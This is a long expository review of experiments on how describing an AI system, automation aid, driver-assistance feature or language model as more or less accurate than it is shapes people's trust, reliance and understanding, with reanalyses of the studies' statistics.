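Two experiments from 2026 varied the AI's stated accuracy while its real accuracy stayed the same. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. Participants believed they were using several AI systems, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy. In fact, all the advice came from one system that was right about 93% of the time. The stated accuracy did not significantly affect how well people did, whether the advice was right or wrong.

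This seems to conflict with Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating study, but matching faces was much easier than guessing speed daters' intentions. A typical participant could match a typical pair of faces correctly about 92% of the time without advice, and so had little reason to rely on the AI, whatever its stated accuracy. In the speed-dating study, people's first answers were right only 54% of the time in the first half and 63% in the second. The face study was also small, and each person saw only three or four wrong recommendations under each description, so it could easily have missed an effect on over-reliance.

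*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that the wording of an accuracy figure may matter. In the first experiment, 175 students classified pictures of tissue as diseased or healthy according to whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI gave advice that was right 83% of the time, but always wrong for samples with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Some students read that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, some read that 20% were wrong, and some read nothing about its accuracy. On the samples where the AI was always wrong, the "80% correct" group misclassified 20%, the "20% wrong" group 13%, and the group given no information 29%. Only the difference between the last two groups was significant, and only in the second half of the trials with advice. Where the advice was right, the groups did equally well.

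Here, a general statement reduced over-reliance without causing under-reliance. This was possible because anyone who looked carefully could see which colour was more common. The statement did not specify where the AI failed, but it may have prompted students to look. People cannot check the AI's answer this way from a speed-dating profile.

The same experiment shows that people can judge an AI's overall accuracy well and still misjudge its individual answers. The students who had read nothing accepted the most bad advice, but when all the students later estimated how often the AI had been wrong, this group came closest. Their average estimate was 22%, and the true figure was 17%. The "20% wrong" group guessed 27%, and the "80% correct" group 35%.

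Nobody seems to have repeated the speed-dating experiments with a language model. Jones and colleagues note that no study of persuasion by language models had systematically varied either the stated or the observed accuracy. Their own experiments varied only the observed accuracy. The first experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and gave participants feedback after each conversation. A model that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded over 56% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Participants rated the frequency of its errors at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for a model that always argued for the right answer.

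The fifth conversation was about a question the participant had felt unsure about. The model had been wrong in all four earlier conversations, and participants had seen the correct answer each time. Even so, 61% of them switched to its answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance.

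## Cruise control and monitoring aids described as better or worse than they are

The speed-dating participants used their model for a single session. Drivers keep a car for years, and operators may work with the same alarm system every day, so they have far more time to learn from experience that a description was false. *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (Barg-Walkow and Rogers, 2016) tested longer use in two experiments, one lasting two days and the other four. Participants did two tasks at once, with help from an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. The aid was introduced as 90% reliable to some people, 75% to others and 60% to the rest.

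Before using the aid, people expected it to be about as reliable as they had been told. The two false figures, 90% and 60%, were each off by 15 points. People who had heard 90% judged the aid's reliability about correctly after the first day, but people who had heard 60% underrated it to the end, even in the four-day experiment.

Their behaviour hardly reflected these beliefs. Barg-Walkow and Rogers measured how often people acted on the aid's alerts and how often they took its silence to mean nothing was wrong. They found few differences between the groups, and use of the aid generally held steady or grew with experience.

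That is odd, because people who thought the aid was right only 60% of the time had a reason to ignore it. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that an aid with a reliability below about 70–75% may leave people worse off than no aid. It also notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save their attention for other work, and these participants had two tasks. An aid that is right 75% of the time is close to the point where it stops being worth using, so it isn't clear whether people would have done better using it more or less.

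Telling operators how reliable a system is can still help. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which operators who knew a system's reliability relied on it more appropriately than operators who didn't. Barg-Walkow and Rogers compared true figures with false ones, but didn't compare either with giving no figure.

### Why a low figure may last longer

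Part of the reason may be arithmetic. Suppose someone wonders whether the accuracy figure they heard is correct or whether the aid is actually right 75% of the time. The table shows how strongly each observation favours one figure over the other.

| What the person sees | After hearing 90% | After hearing 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One correct output | 1.2 to 1 for 90% | 1.25 to 1 for 75% |
| One error | 2.5 to 1 for 75% | 1.6 to 1 for 60% |
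| 20 outputs, 15 of them correct | 6.3 to 1 for 75% | 2.7 to 1 for 75% |

One error is much stronger evidence against the 90% figure than one success is against the 60% figure. At this rate, a perfectly rational observer would need about 32 outputs to reach odds of 20 to 1 against the 90% figure, and about 60 against the 60% figure.

This can explain a delay, but probably not one of four days. In a similar experiment from Rogers's laboratory, people dealt with 160 events in about 80 minutes, which would be enough to reject either figure.

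People may also notice errors more than successes. Someone who remembers every error but only half of the successes would recall 7.5 successes and 5 errors from a typical 20 outputs, and would conclude that the aid is right 60% of the time. This would seem to confirm the figure for a person who had been told 60%. If people gave equal weight to the figure they had heard and their own memory, those told 90% would settle on the correct figure of 75%, but only because the overstated claim and the biased memory cancel out. Those told the true figure would settle on 67.5%.

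These numbers are only illustrative, but they match the pattern Barg-Walkow and Rogers found for the two false figures. They also fit the wider tendency, described in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, for people to underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless. The speed-dating experiments had a similar imbalance within one session, where the low figure still limited people's reliance after a perfect score.

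### The first twenty minutes

Describing an aid can briefly affect how people use it. Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009), in *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, had 120 people, half aged about 20 and half about 70, play the manager of a warehouse. They matched packages to a list while an automated aid told them when a truck was full. They could look into the truck to check, but this hid the packages. The aid was right 90% of the time for the first hour.

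Some participants were told that the aid was a proven product that should make no errors, and others that it was an untested prototype that should perform poorly. In the first 20 minutes, younger adults depended on the aid 58% of the time after the positive description and 40.5% after the negative one. Among older adults, the gap was less than five percentage points and not significant.

Mayer and colleagues conclude that the effect of the descriptions had gone by the second 20 minutes, but their data suggest a slower decline. Younger adults who had heard the flattering description still acted on the aid's alerts 15.5 percentage points more often in the second period and 10.5 points more often in the third. The effect was no longer statistically significant, but with 20 people per description, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size. Either way, an effect that fades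 within about an hour would be hard to see in a comparison of whole days, which may be why Barg-Walkow and Rogers found so little.

A third description presented the aid as very reliable but capable of error, and explained what misses and false alarms are. Younger adults who heard it depended on the aid only 35% of the time, although their expectations of its performance were about as high as those of people who had heard the flattering description. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people who knew the types of error became better at spotting them and so underestimated the aid. They regard the extra checking as a loss, since the aid was usually right.

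### Three descriptions of the same cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to step in. In 2013, Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published an experiment on how the information drivers first receive about such a system affects them over time. Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports the results.

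The 51 participants drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, always with the same cruise control. Each had read one of three descriptions of the system, with 17 people per description. Beggiato and Krems tracked trust, acceptance and the drivers' *mental model* (their understanding of what the system does and where it fails). The drivers also had a visual side task. Doing less of it as a difficult situation approached suggested that they expected the problem.

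| Description | Mental model | Trust and acceptance | Attention to possible problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic, with the actual problems | The pattern the others moved towards | Rose steadily | Drivers cut back on the side task in advance |
| Idealised, with the problems left out | Moved towards the realistic one | Began slightly higher, then fell steadily without recovering | Drivers cut back only after meeting a problem once |
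| Wrong, with added problems that never occurred | Moved towards the realistic one as the added problems faded | Began lower, then rose steadily | Awareness had weakened by the second drive |

Drivers who had read the realistic description paid more attention when the system was likely to fail, and their trust still rose. A general warning cannot produce this result. The best evidence of the extra attention comes from the first drive, because on later drives drivers could remember where the system had failed. The side task is also only an indirect measure, since a driver who looks up from it may still brake too late.

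The expectation-confirmation model does not easily explain why trust kept falling among drivers given the idealised description. Under that model, drivers are disappointed when they meet problems they did not expect. But these drivers' mental models became more realistic with experience, so the same problems should have surprised them less on later drives.

The explanation proposed in the thesis is that trust and acceptance suffer when people have to work harder to correct their mental model. That can't be the whole explanation, because drivers who had read about invented problems also had a false mental model to correct, and their trust rose. Perhaps drivers accept a limit as part of the product if they have read about it, but see it as a defect, or as something the manufacturer hid, if they discover it on the road. The experiment did not test this.

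Trust can recover after a surprise. In *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), 47 people rode in a simulated automated car, and 23 of them experienced a malfunction that made the car pull over and stop. Twelve of the 23 had learned beforehand that glare from large white surfaces could confuse the sensors, and had practised such a stop. Their trust barely changed after the malfunction, from 5.75 to 5.67 on a seven-point scale. The other 11 knew only that the car had a safe mode, and their trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13. It rose to 5.55 by the next measurement and 5.96 by the end of the drive.

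The recovery probably depended on the faultless drive that Kraus and colleagues' drivers had after their one harmless malfunction, whereas drivers in the cruise-control experiment kept meeting the same limits. Kraus and colleagues' advance information did not significantly lower trust at the start (5.19 with it and 5.33 without), although the groups were small enough that a moderate effect could have gone undetected. The informed drivers had also practised the stop, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the practice.

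### A percentage compared with a list of problems

The two repeated-use experiments seem to contradict each other. Barg-Walkow and Rogers found that an overly favourable description did little lasting harm, while an overly unfavourable one had a lasting effect. Beggiato and Krems found lasting harm from the favourable description and a quick recovery from the unfavourable one.

The two experiments' results on favourable descriptions differ less than it seems. In both, people soon stopped believing the descriptions. Barg-Walkow and Rogers report how reliable people thought the aid was, not how much they trusted it. People who had been told it was 90% reliable may have been disappointed as well as better informed.

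The thesis suggests a possible explanation for the disagreement over unfavourable descriptions. Drivers tended to forget the invented problems because they never experienced them on the simulated motorway. But an aid that is wrong a quarter of the time makes errors regularly, so people who have heard that it is right 60% of the time keep seeing errors that seem to fit that description.

The form of the information may also explain why only one of the experiments found a clear effect on behaviour. Drivers can use a list of problems to work out when to watch the road more closely, but they can't do that with a percentage.

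### Months of real driving

Drivers also forget accurate warnings. *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015) followed 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control. The participants read the owner's manual, then drove a real car with the system ten times over the same route within two months. Their trust and acceptance rose quickly at first, levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 3.5 hours at the wheel, and did not fall later. The simulator drivers given the realistic description showed the same pattern, but everyone in the on-road study had read the manual, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it.

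However, limits that the drivers did not encounter tended to drop out of their mental models, even though the manual had described them correctly. So the invented problems in the simulator may have faded without drivers finding out that they were false, since a driver cannot easily tell a problem that has not happened yet from one that never will. This is a serious weakness of advance warnings, because people are most likely to forget the rare failures, which are also hard to catch. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of the limits from time to time, for instance on the car's display, but they did not test whether reminders work.

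Owners don't reliably learn the limits by themselves. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (2022) followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. At the start and five more times over six months, they took a test of how well they understood the system. On average they improved, mostly because they learned more about what the system could not do. But the improvement came from people who already knew a lot. Those who knew little did not improve, and some of them did worse at the end than at the start or were very confident in what they knew.

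In the simulator, by contrast, all the drivers given false descriptions moved towards a realistic understanding of the system. The simulated route put every driver through the same problems three times, while an owner may drive for months without meeting them, or may not understand what happened. After six months, the owners understood the system better than a comparison group with minimal training, but less well than a thoroughly trained one. Their test scores did not predict how they handled difficult situations in a simulator at the end, possibly because the sample was small, but the results supported a link between understanding and driving performance when combined with data from an earlier study.

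Newer cars may also offer advice and hold a conversation, which gives drivers another source of expectations. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) raises the possibility that a pleasant conversation after a driving error could restore a driver's acceptance before the car drives any better. The paper proposes separately varying the quality of the advice and the quality of the driving, then tracking which tasks drivers hand over and how closely they watch the car.

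## A skin-lesion classifier with its limitations disclosed

Drivers who had read about a cruise control's actual problems knew when to look up from their side task. The makers of an image classifier can seldom list its problems this way, because the model learned from examples and nobody fully knows what rules it follows. They can at least warn users that it is sometimes unstable. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning in a preregistered experiment with 418 adults in the United Kingdom. "XAI" stands for explainable AI, which shows users some of the basis for its outputs.

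The classifier used a magnified photograph to estimate whether a mark on the skin was a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Participants saw each photograph with a melanoma score from 0 to 100 and a heat map of the areas that had most influenced that score. They also saw a reliability score, which was low when the photograph was unlike those the model had learned from.

All participants learned the common signs of melanoma and read a plain-language description of the classifier's overall accuracy. The rest of the introduction came in five versions. One group saw no examples, another saw two good examples, a third saw two bad ones, and a fourth saw one of each. The "bad" examples were low-confidence predictions, not mistakes. The fifth group saw one of each plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the classifier's output.

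Each participant then judged 15 cases from one of five sets. Every set contained at least one confident correct prediction and one confident wrong one, along with cases with conflicting signals, such as a melanoma score of 98 with a reliability score of 11. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy on sliders from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who best estimated the classifier's accuracy over the 15 cases earned a £1.50 bonus.

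People hardly distinguished between the three questions. Their answers correlated at 0.87 to 0.93, so Ventura and colleagues combined the two questions about trust. Before and after the cases, participants also filled in a 30-item questionnaire about their trust in the system as a whole.

### Higher ratings after a disclosed weakness

The table shows how many points each group's average ratings on the 100-point scale were above those of the group that saw no examples.

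| Introduction | Trust | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| Bad examples | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| One of each | +4.4 | +3.2 |
| One of each, plus the demonstrated weakness | +6.3 | +5.9 |

Only the differences in the last row were significant. Trust averaged about 67 without examples and 73 with the demonstrated weakness, and estimated accuracy averaged about 69 and 75. These gaps remained nearly as large after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as people's general readiness to trust AI, but the corresponding gap on the questionnaire was no longer significant. Results for good and bad examples did not differ significantly.

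The people who learned about a weakness rated the classifier higher. They had apparently taken in the information, since they scored 3.99 out of 5 on a check of the introduction, while the other groups scored 3.40.

The demonstration may have contributed little to the increase. The fairest comparison is with the people who saw one example of each kind, because their introduction lacked only the demonstration. Their trust ratings were 1.9 points lower and their accuracy estimates 2.7 points lower, and neither difference was significant. Much of the gap in the last row could therefore come from seeing examples. In the email study, people who had seen how the assistant worked also raised their estimates of its accuracy, even though one of the examples was a mistake.

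Admitting a weakness may also look like honesty. One participant in *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a study of disclaimers, had more confidence in the AI's information because they felt a disclaimer made it seem aware of its limitations. Ventura and colleagues' participants may also have taken the demonstration literally. It concerned altered photographs, but the 15 cases used original ones, which participants had no particular reason to doubt.

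### Distance from measured performance

Higher ratings are an improvement only if the earlier ones were too low, so Ventura and colleagues measured calibration as the distance between people's ratings and the classifier's performance. They compared the ratings with each of six performance measures, including the classifier's accuracy on the cases the person had seen and its *recall*, the share of real melanomas it caught.

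The choice of benchmark strongly affects the result. For example, if average trust rises from 67 to 73, its distance from an 80% benchmark shrinks from 13 points to 7, but its distance from a 60% benchmark grows from 7 points to 13. In the experiment, the group that saw the weakness demonstrated differed significantly from the group that saw no examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy.

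Ventura and colleagues hypothesized that disclosing limitations would give the best calibration, and they consider this partly confirmed. However, they found no significant difference in any of the five groups between average trust and the accuracy people had encountered, so there was no clear overall miscalibration for the disclosure to correct.

The case set explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the benchmarks, and the introduction explained only another 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how good the predictions in their set were, and that this experience mattered more than the introduction.

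This comparison exaggerates the role of experience. If everyone had rated every case at 70, the distance between rating and accuracy would have been 10 points for a set with 80% accuracy and 5 points for a set with 65%. The case set would then have explained all the variation in distance, even though nobody had noticed any difference between the sets. The trust ratings are better evidence of what people noticed. The case set explained 6.4% of the variation in these ratings, and the introduction explained another 5.4%, or 2.8% counting only differences that held across the case sets. So the cases affected people's judgements, but not ten times as much as the introduction.

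Calibration did not detectably improve with practice either. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this trend was no longer significant once the analysis included the introduction. The researchers could not fit a reliable model of calibration over time, so they could have missed an improvement. Participants also never found out whether a prediction was right, so they had little to learn from.

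The experiment measured participants' judgements, not their reliance on the classifier. Nobody had to diagnose a lesion or decide whether to follow a prediction, so the results don't show whether the higher ratings would have led people to accept more correct predictions, more wrong ones or both. A participant could also be well calibrated on this measure without spotting the classifier's errors.

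The disclosure didn't help people identify mistakes, because someone who knows that blurring can change the classifier's output still can't tell which of 15 ordinary photographs it got wrong. The demonstration showed a real and specific weakness, but in practice it worked as a general caution.

### Accuracy for each type of case

A disclosure can instead describe the kinds of cases on which a model fails. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people, who each labelled 30 items by detecting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone and some saw the answers of an AI introduced as 90% accurate. Others saw the same answers, plus a note whenever an item belonged to a category the AI handled badly. One note read "the model is 20% accurate for this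 type of instance".

The researchers scripted the AI's answers so that it got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 2 of 5 in one weak category and 1 of 5 in another. The weak categories for the reviews were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. For the birds, they were pairs of similar wrens and pairs of similar woodpeckers.

On the reviews, people who had the AI and the notes were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone, and on the birds they were about 8 points more accurate. The AI without notes did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any task. On the satellite images, people working alone were about 90% accurate, and the AI made no significant difference with or without the notes.

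These results support the notes less strongly than they seem to. With about 25 people per group, Cabrera and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy between people who saw the AI's answers with notes and those who saw them without. The notes helped most clearly on the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these than people working alone, and the notes prevented this loss.

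The notes did not help with the weak categories of reviews, perhaps because people did not know how to act on them. Each review is either fake or genuine, so if the AI is right only 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Always following the AI would have got 22 of the 30 reviews right, and reversing its answer in both weak categories would have got 26 right. Even with the notes, participants did worse on average than the AI alone. They might have done better if they had been told plainly to choose the opposite answer in those categories.

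The notes may also have reassured people about the other items. On the reviews, people with notes were more accurate on the ordinary items than people with the AI alone, but the difference was not significant. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that an AI seems more dependable once its errors belong to known categories. However, the notes did not significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they rated it.

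### Flagging likely mistakes

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared an overall accuracy figure with information about individual predictions. Its 272 participants used details such as age, education and working hours to judge whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80% of the 40 cases, and participants learned after each case whether their own answer was correct.

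One group worked without the AI. The others saw its prediction, either alone or with one of three additions: its overall accuracy (80%), its confidence in the prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. The researchers produced the last of these by training a second model to recognise where the first tended to be wrong. A participant might read that the AI was 80% accurate overall but 82.5% accurate for people like this one.

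Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that, for half of the AI's mistakes, the confidence score and the accuracy for similar people were both below 80%, which amounted to a warning. For the other half, both figures were misleadingly high. The table compares the odds that people followed the AI with the odds when they saw only its prediction. A value of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Information added to the prediction | AI right | AI wrong, with a warning | AI wrong, without a warning | Average score |
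|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 79.0% |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.31 | 79.6% |
| Confidence in this prediction | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 | 82.5% |
| Accuracy for similar people | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 | 81.5% |

The overall figure raised the odds that people followed the AI by about a third whether the AI was right or wrong, although only the increase for correct predictions was significant. In terms of the earlier example with easy and hard cases, the overall figure raised both *p* and *q*, so accuracy barely changed. The case-by-case figures made people more likely to follow correct predictions and less likely to follow flagged mistakes. Both groups that saw these figures scored significantly higher than people working alone, who averaged 78.0%.

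Specific information helps people identify which outputs need checking, so they can become more sceptical of those and less sceptical of the rest. A general caution, like the overall figure, doesn't help them tell the two groups apart.

With both kinds of case-by-case figure, people followed the AI's flagged mistakes less often but followed its unflagged mistakes more often. These effects offset each other, so neither kind of figure significantly changed how often people followed the AI's mistakes overall. Most of the gain came from people following the AI more when it was right. An incomplete list of failures may also lead people to rely more on the AI where it has unlisted failures, if they take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety.

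Behzad and colleagues conclude that accuracy for similar people calibrated trust slightly better than confidence scores did. The groups shown these two kinds of information did not differ significantly in following the AI's mistakes, and the group with confidence scores had the higher average score. Confidence scores had no detectable effect on switching in Rechkemmer and Yin's speed-dating study, but participants in the income study saw both high and low scores and could treat the predictions differently.

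General warnings can still sometimes help. In further experiments with tissue samples, Vicente and Matute warned some people that AI can make errors and be biased, without giving any figure. In one experiment, with 198 people, those who read the warning were less likely to repeat the AI's systematic mistake when they later classified samples alone. In another, with 243 people, those who had the AI's help made more errors than those who had worked without it, although the warning gave some protection. A reminder to look closely is useful when people can check the answer themselves, as they could here, but a person without medical training may learn much less from looking harder at a mole.

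### Lessons learned in advance

Both Cabrera et al. and Behzad et al. displayed the information beside the case it concerned. People who read about a model's weaknesses beforehand have to remember them and recognise when they apply. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar et al. (2023) taught people to do both before asking them to decide whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light.

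All participants read a card that gave the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on several categories of image. Some also took lessons. In each lesson, they tried an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and read a description of similar images with advice to use or ignore the AI. They also saw a gallery of such images. Participants who used the AI without lessons were 77.2% accurate, slightly below people alone (78.5%) and the AI alone (79.0%). Those who took the lessons were 82.6% accurate, significantly higher than those who used the AI without them.

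The card may have failed partly because its categories were hard to use. It gave the AI's accuracy as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights, 62% for those with one to four and 86% for those with none. Anyone who can sort an image into these categories already knows whether it contains a traffic light. A useful category has to describe something people can see before they know the answer, such as an empty highway at night.

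Similar lessons did not help people answer exam questions with GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Accuracy was 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them. Alone, the model scored 72.9% and people scored 52.8%, so many participants may have had no better answer even when they knew the model was weak on a subject.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, therefore used the same descriptions to test whether people could predict the failures of the large language model (LLM). After the lessons, 18 of 20 participants were better at judging when to use it. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the same questions before and after the lessons, since the study had no comparison group without lessons.

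The lessons also misled people on some subjects. The accuracy of people's predictions fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not fit. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, which the lessons mentioned explicitly.

Not every pattern of failure is worth teaching. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for choosing among them:

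coverage = the model's errors in a category / all its errors

error ratio = the model's errors in a category / its correct answers in that category

A category with low coverage accounts for few of the model's mistakes. Warning people not to use the model in a category with a low error ratio would mostly lead them to reject correct answers. The researchers looked for categories of school mathematics with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning that the model was wrong at least one time in three. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found five, which together covered 37.6% of its errors. For the more capable GPT-4o, they found only one, which covered 11.2%. A user who correctly applied a warning about that category would still be unprepared for almost nine in ten of GPT-4o's mistakes.

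## Language models introduced as stronger or weaker than they are

People who open a chatbot are more likely to know its name, its ranking, or a colleague's opinion that it beats a rival than to have read a list of the questions it gets wrong. Morabito and colleagues tested whether such an introduction still affects people's opinion of a language model after they have used it.

The experiment had 162 participants in the United States. Each used one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each family had a bottom-, middle- and top-tier model, based on public benchmark rankings. For GPT, these were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5. A landing page showed the name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity of the model the participant was supposedly using, next to those of the others in its family. The page could describe a model from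 any of the three tiers, regardless of which model the participant was actually using.

| Model in use | Described as bottom tier | Described as middle tier | Described as top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom tier | Matched | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle tier | Undersold | Matched | Oversold |
| Top tier | Undersold | Undersold | Matched |

With nine people for each combination in each family, 54 people had an oversold model, 54 a matched one and 54 an undersold one.

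Everyone did three tasks in the same order. They first prompted the model to produce an image as close as possible to a target picture, then wrote a message applying for a sales job, and finally made up funny phrases to fit three sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The best entry in each task won $10. Before and after the session, they rated how useful and easy to use the model was (on a five-point scale) and how intelligent it seemed (on a seven-point scale). Before and after each task, they rated their confidence that they could do it well with the model, and afterwards they said whether the model had fallen short of, met or exceeded their expectations. GPT-5 scored the finished work from 1 to 5.

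### A gap that narrowed but did not close

At the start, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46, the matched group at 5.33 and the undersold group at 4.79, so most of the gap came from people who had read a modest description. The ratings of usefulness and ease were closer together, at 4.21, 4.05 and 3.96. According to one sentence in the paper, participants completed these first questionnaires before seeing the landing page. That is presumably a mistake, since the page could not then have influenced their ratings.

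After the three tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen. Ratings changed more when the description was further from the truth. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not close. They report how much each group's ratings changed but do not tabulate the final ratings or test the final difference, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

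Any remaining gap is more striking because the oversold group had worse models. Of its 54 members, 36 used a bottom-tier model and none used a top-tier one, while in the undersold group the pattern was reversed. If people had come to judge the models by what they could do, the oversold group should have ended up rating its models lower.

### Quality followed the real model

The quality score of the finished work rose by 0.44 standard deviations with each step up in the model's true tier. Each step up in the description, from undersold to matched or from matched to oversold, had an estimated effect of 0.14 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.276). The model's true tier affected the job messages and the acronyms but not the images, which the same image generator drew for everyone.

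This result is weak evidence that descriptions do not affect quality. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.38 for the description's effect, so a flattering description might improve quality almost as much as a better model does, or slightly reduce it.

The quality scores may also be unreliable. Three people rated a sample of the work, and their scores correlated with one another at only 0.30 on average. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs about as strongly overall, but the correlation was 0.58 for the images and only 0.17 for the messages and 0.16 for the acronyms, the two tasks where the better models did better. Some of the work GPT-5 scored had also been produced with GPT-5, and AI judges tend to favour their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that most of this preference remained when the judges could not see which model had written an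 answer, which suggests that they respond to its style. Morabito and colleagues consider their quality results more reliable for the Claude models, where GPT-5's scores agreed better with those of the human raters.

They suggest why users' opinions of the model could change here without the quality of their work changing. In the speed-dating and loan experiments, people chose whether to accept a recommendation, so anything that increased their trust could directly change how many answers they got right. A language model writes the draft whatever its user thinks of it, so a user with a low opinion of it can still hand in a good draft.

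However, the rubric covered only naturalness, professionalism, persuasiveness and writing quality. One job message with a perfect score credited the fictional applicant with raising a "win rate" from 22% to 33%, and the scoring did not check whether such claims were true. Users who stopped checking facts because the model had been oversold to them would not have lost any points for factual errors.

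### Learning without a score

Ratings of the model's usefulness and ease of use, and of its intelligence, improved among people who felt that it had met or exceeded their expectations (β = 0.47 and 0.50) and among those who had grown more confident about doing the tasks with it (β = 0.47 and 0.36). People's task scores had almost no relation to changes in the ratings of usefulness and ease of use (β = −0.01) and no significant relation to changes in perceived intelligence (β = 0.11).

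The result for expectations is not very surprising, because someone who has just said that a model fell short will probably also rate it low. The result for confidence is more informative, because those questions were about the user. But these are correlations, and confidence may have grown because people liked the model. Noise in the quality scores would also have hidden a modest relationship between quality and opinion.

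Even so, Morabito and colleagues' participants had little chance to learn how good their model was. Nobody told them how their work had scored, and they could not see what another model would have produced from the same prompt. When an acronym was dull, they had to decide whether to blame the model, their prompt or an awkward set of letters. The human raters' scores for the acronyms correlated at just 0.23, so participants could not simply have judged the quality by looking. In the speed-dating study, by contrast, participants saw the model's score after 20 predictions, and the stated accuracy then mattered much less.

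A score would have been of limited help to participants. With a difference of 0.44 standard deviations per tier, and assuming scores follow a bell curve, a session with a top-tier model would outscore one with a bottom-tier model only about 73% of the time. For neighbouring tiers the figure is about 62%. One session is a very small sample, so it would be reasonable for a user to give the landing page some weight, but the page was false for two-thirds of the participants.

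People may also fail to test a claim they could easily check. In Kosch and colleagues' first word-puzzle experiment, some participants read that the puzzles would get easier after a mistake and harder after a correct answer. In fact, the difficulty did not adapt to their answers. After 20 puzzles, these participants still agreed more strongly that the puzzles had adapted well than did participants who had been told to expect no adaptation (4.30 against 3.54 on a seven-point scale). Kosch and colleagues suggest that participants noticed when an easy puzzle followed a mistake and took it as confirmation, while cases that did not fit made less of an impression.

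### Short prompts and copied wording

On the acronym task, the oversold group sent more messages, and these were shorter, closer together and more often *directive*, meaning bare orders such as "Try again". The undersold group more often built on the model's last reply, for instance by naming the suggestion they liked and asking for more on the same theme. The oversold group's acronyms were closer to the model's text, with an average similarity of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for the matched group and 0.17 for the undersold group.

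Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the description, but they compared the three groups without adjusting for the models people actually used. A bottom-tier model is more likely to produce a bad acronym, and someone who gets several bad acronyms in a row will probably type "try again" however the landing page described the model. The matched group fell between the other two on the number, length and timing of messages, as one would expect if only the real model mattered.

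The copying is harder to explain by the real model alone. The oversold and undersold groups together had the same mix of models as the matched group. If copying depended only on the real model, the matched group's similarity score should have been about 0.25, halfway between the other two, but it was 0.15. The description can't be the only cause either, for the same reason. Perhaps people copied most when a weak model was described as strong, because they trusted suggestions they would otherwise have rewritten.

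The similarity measure may be misleading, though. It compares each submission with a whole message from the model, so an acronym copied word for word would score low if the model had listed ten and high if it had given only one. Bare orders may have raised the scores just by producing shorter replies.

These differences in behaviour were clear only in the last task, which was also the most open-ended, so either its position or its open-endedness could explain why they appeared there. The researchers recorded 17 measures of behaviour for each task, 51 in all, and did not correct their p-values for the number of tests. Chance alone would make two or three of 51 comparisons significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, which classified the messages, agreed only fairly well with human annotators. Its errors would make a real difference between the groups harder to detect but would not create one.

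### An AI that was not there

In a placebo study, the AI does nothing, so any effect must come from what people believe about it. In their second experiment, Kosch and colleagues gave 75 people two sets of word puzzles, 40 in each, with supposed help from an AI on one set. People expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 24.5 and 24.3. Their forecasts were more accurate when they believed an AI was helping, because they underestimated what they could do alone, but this belief could lead them to credit the AI with their own work.

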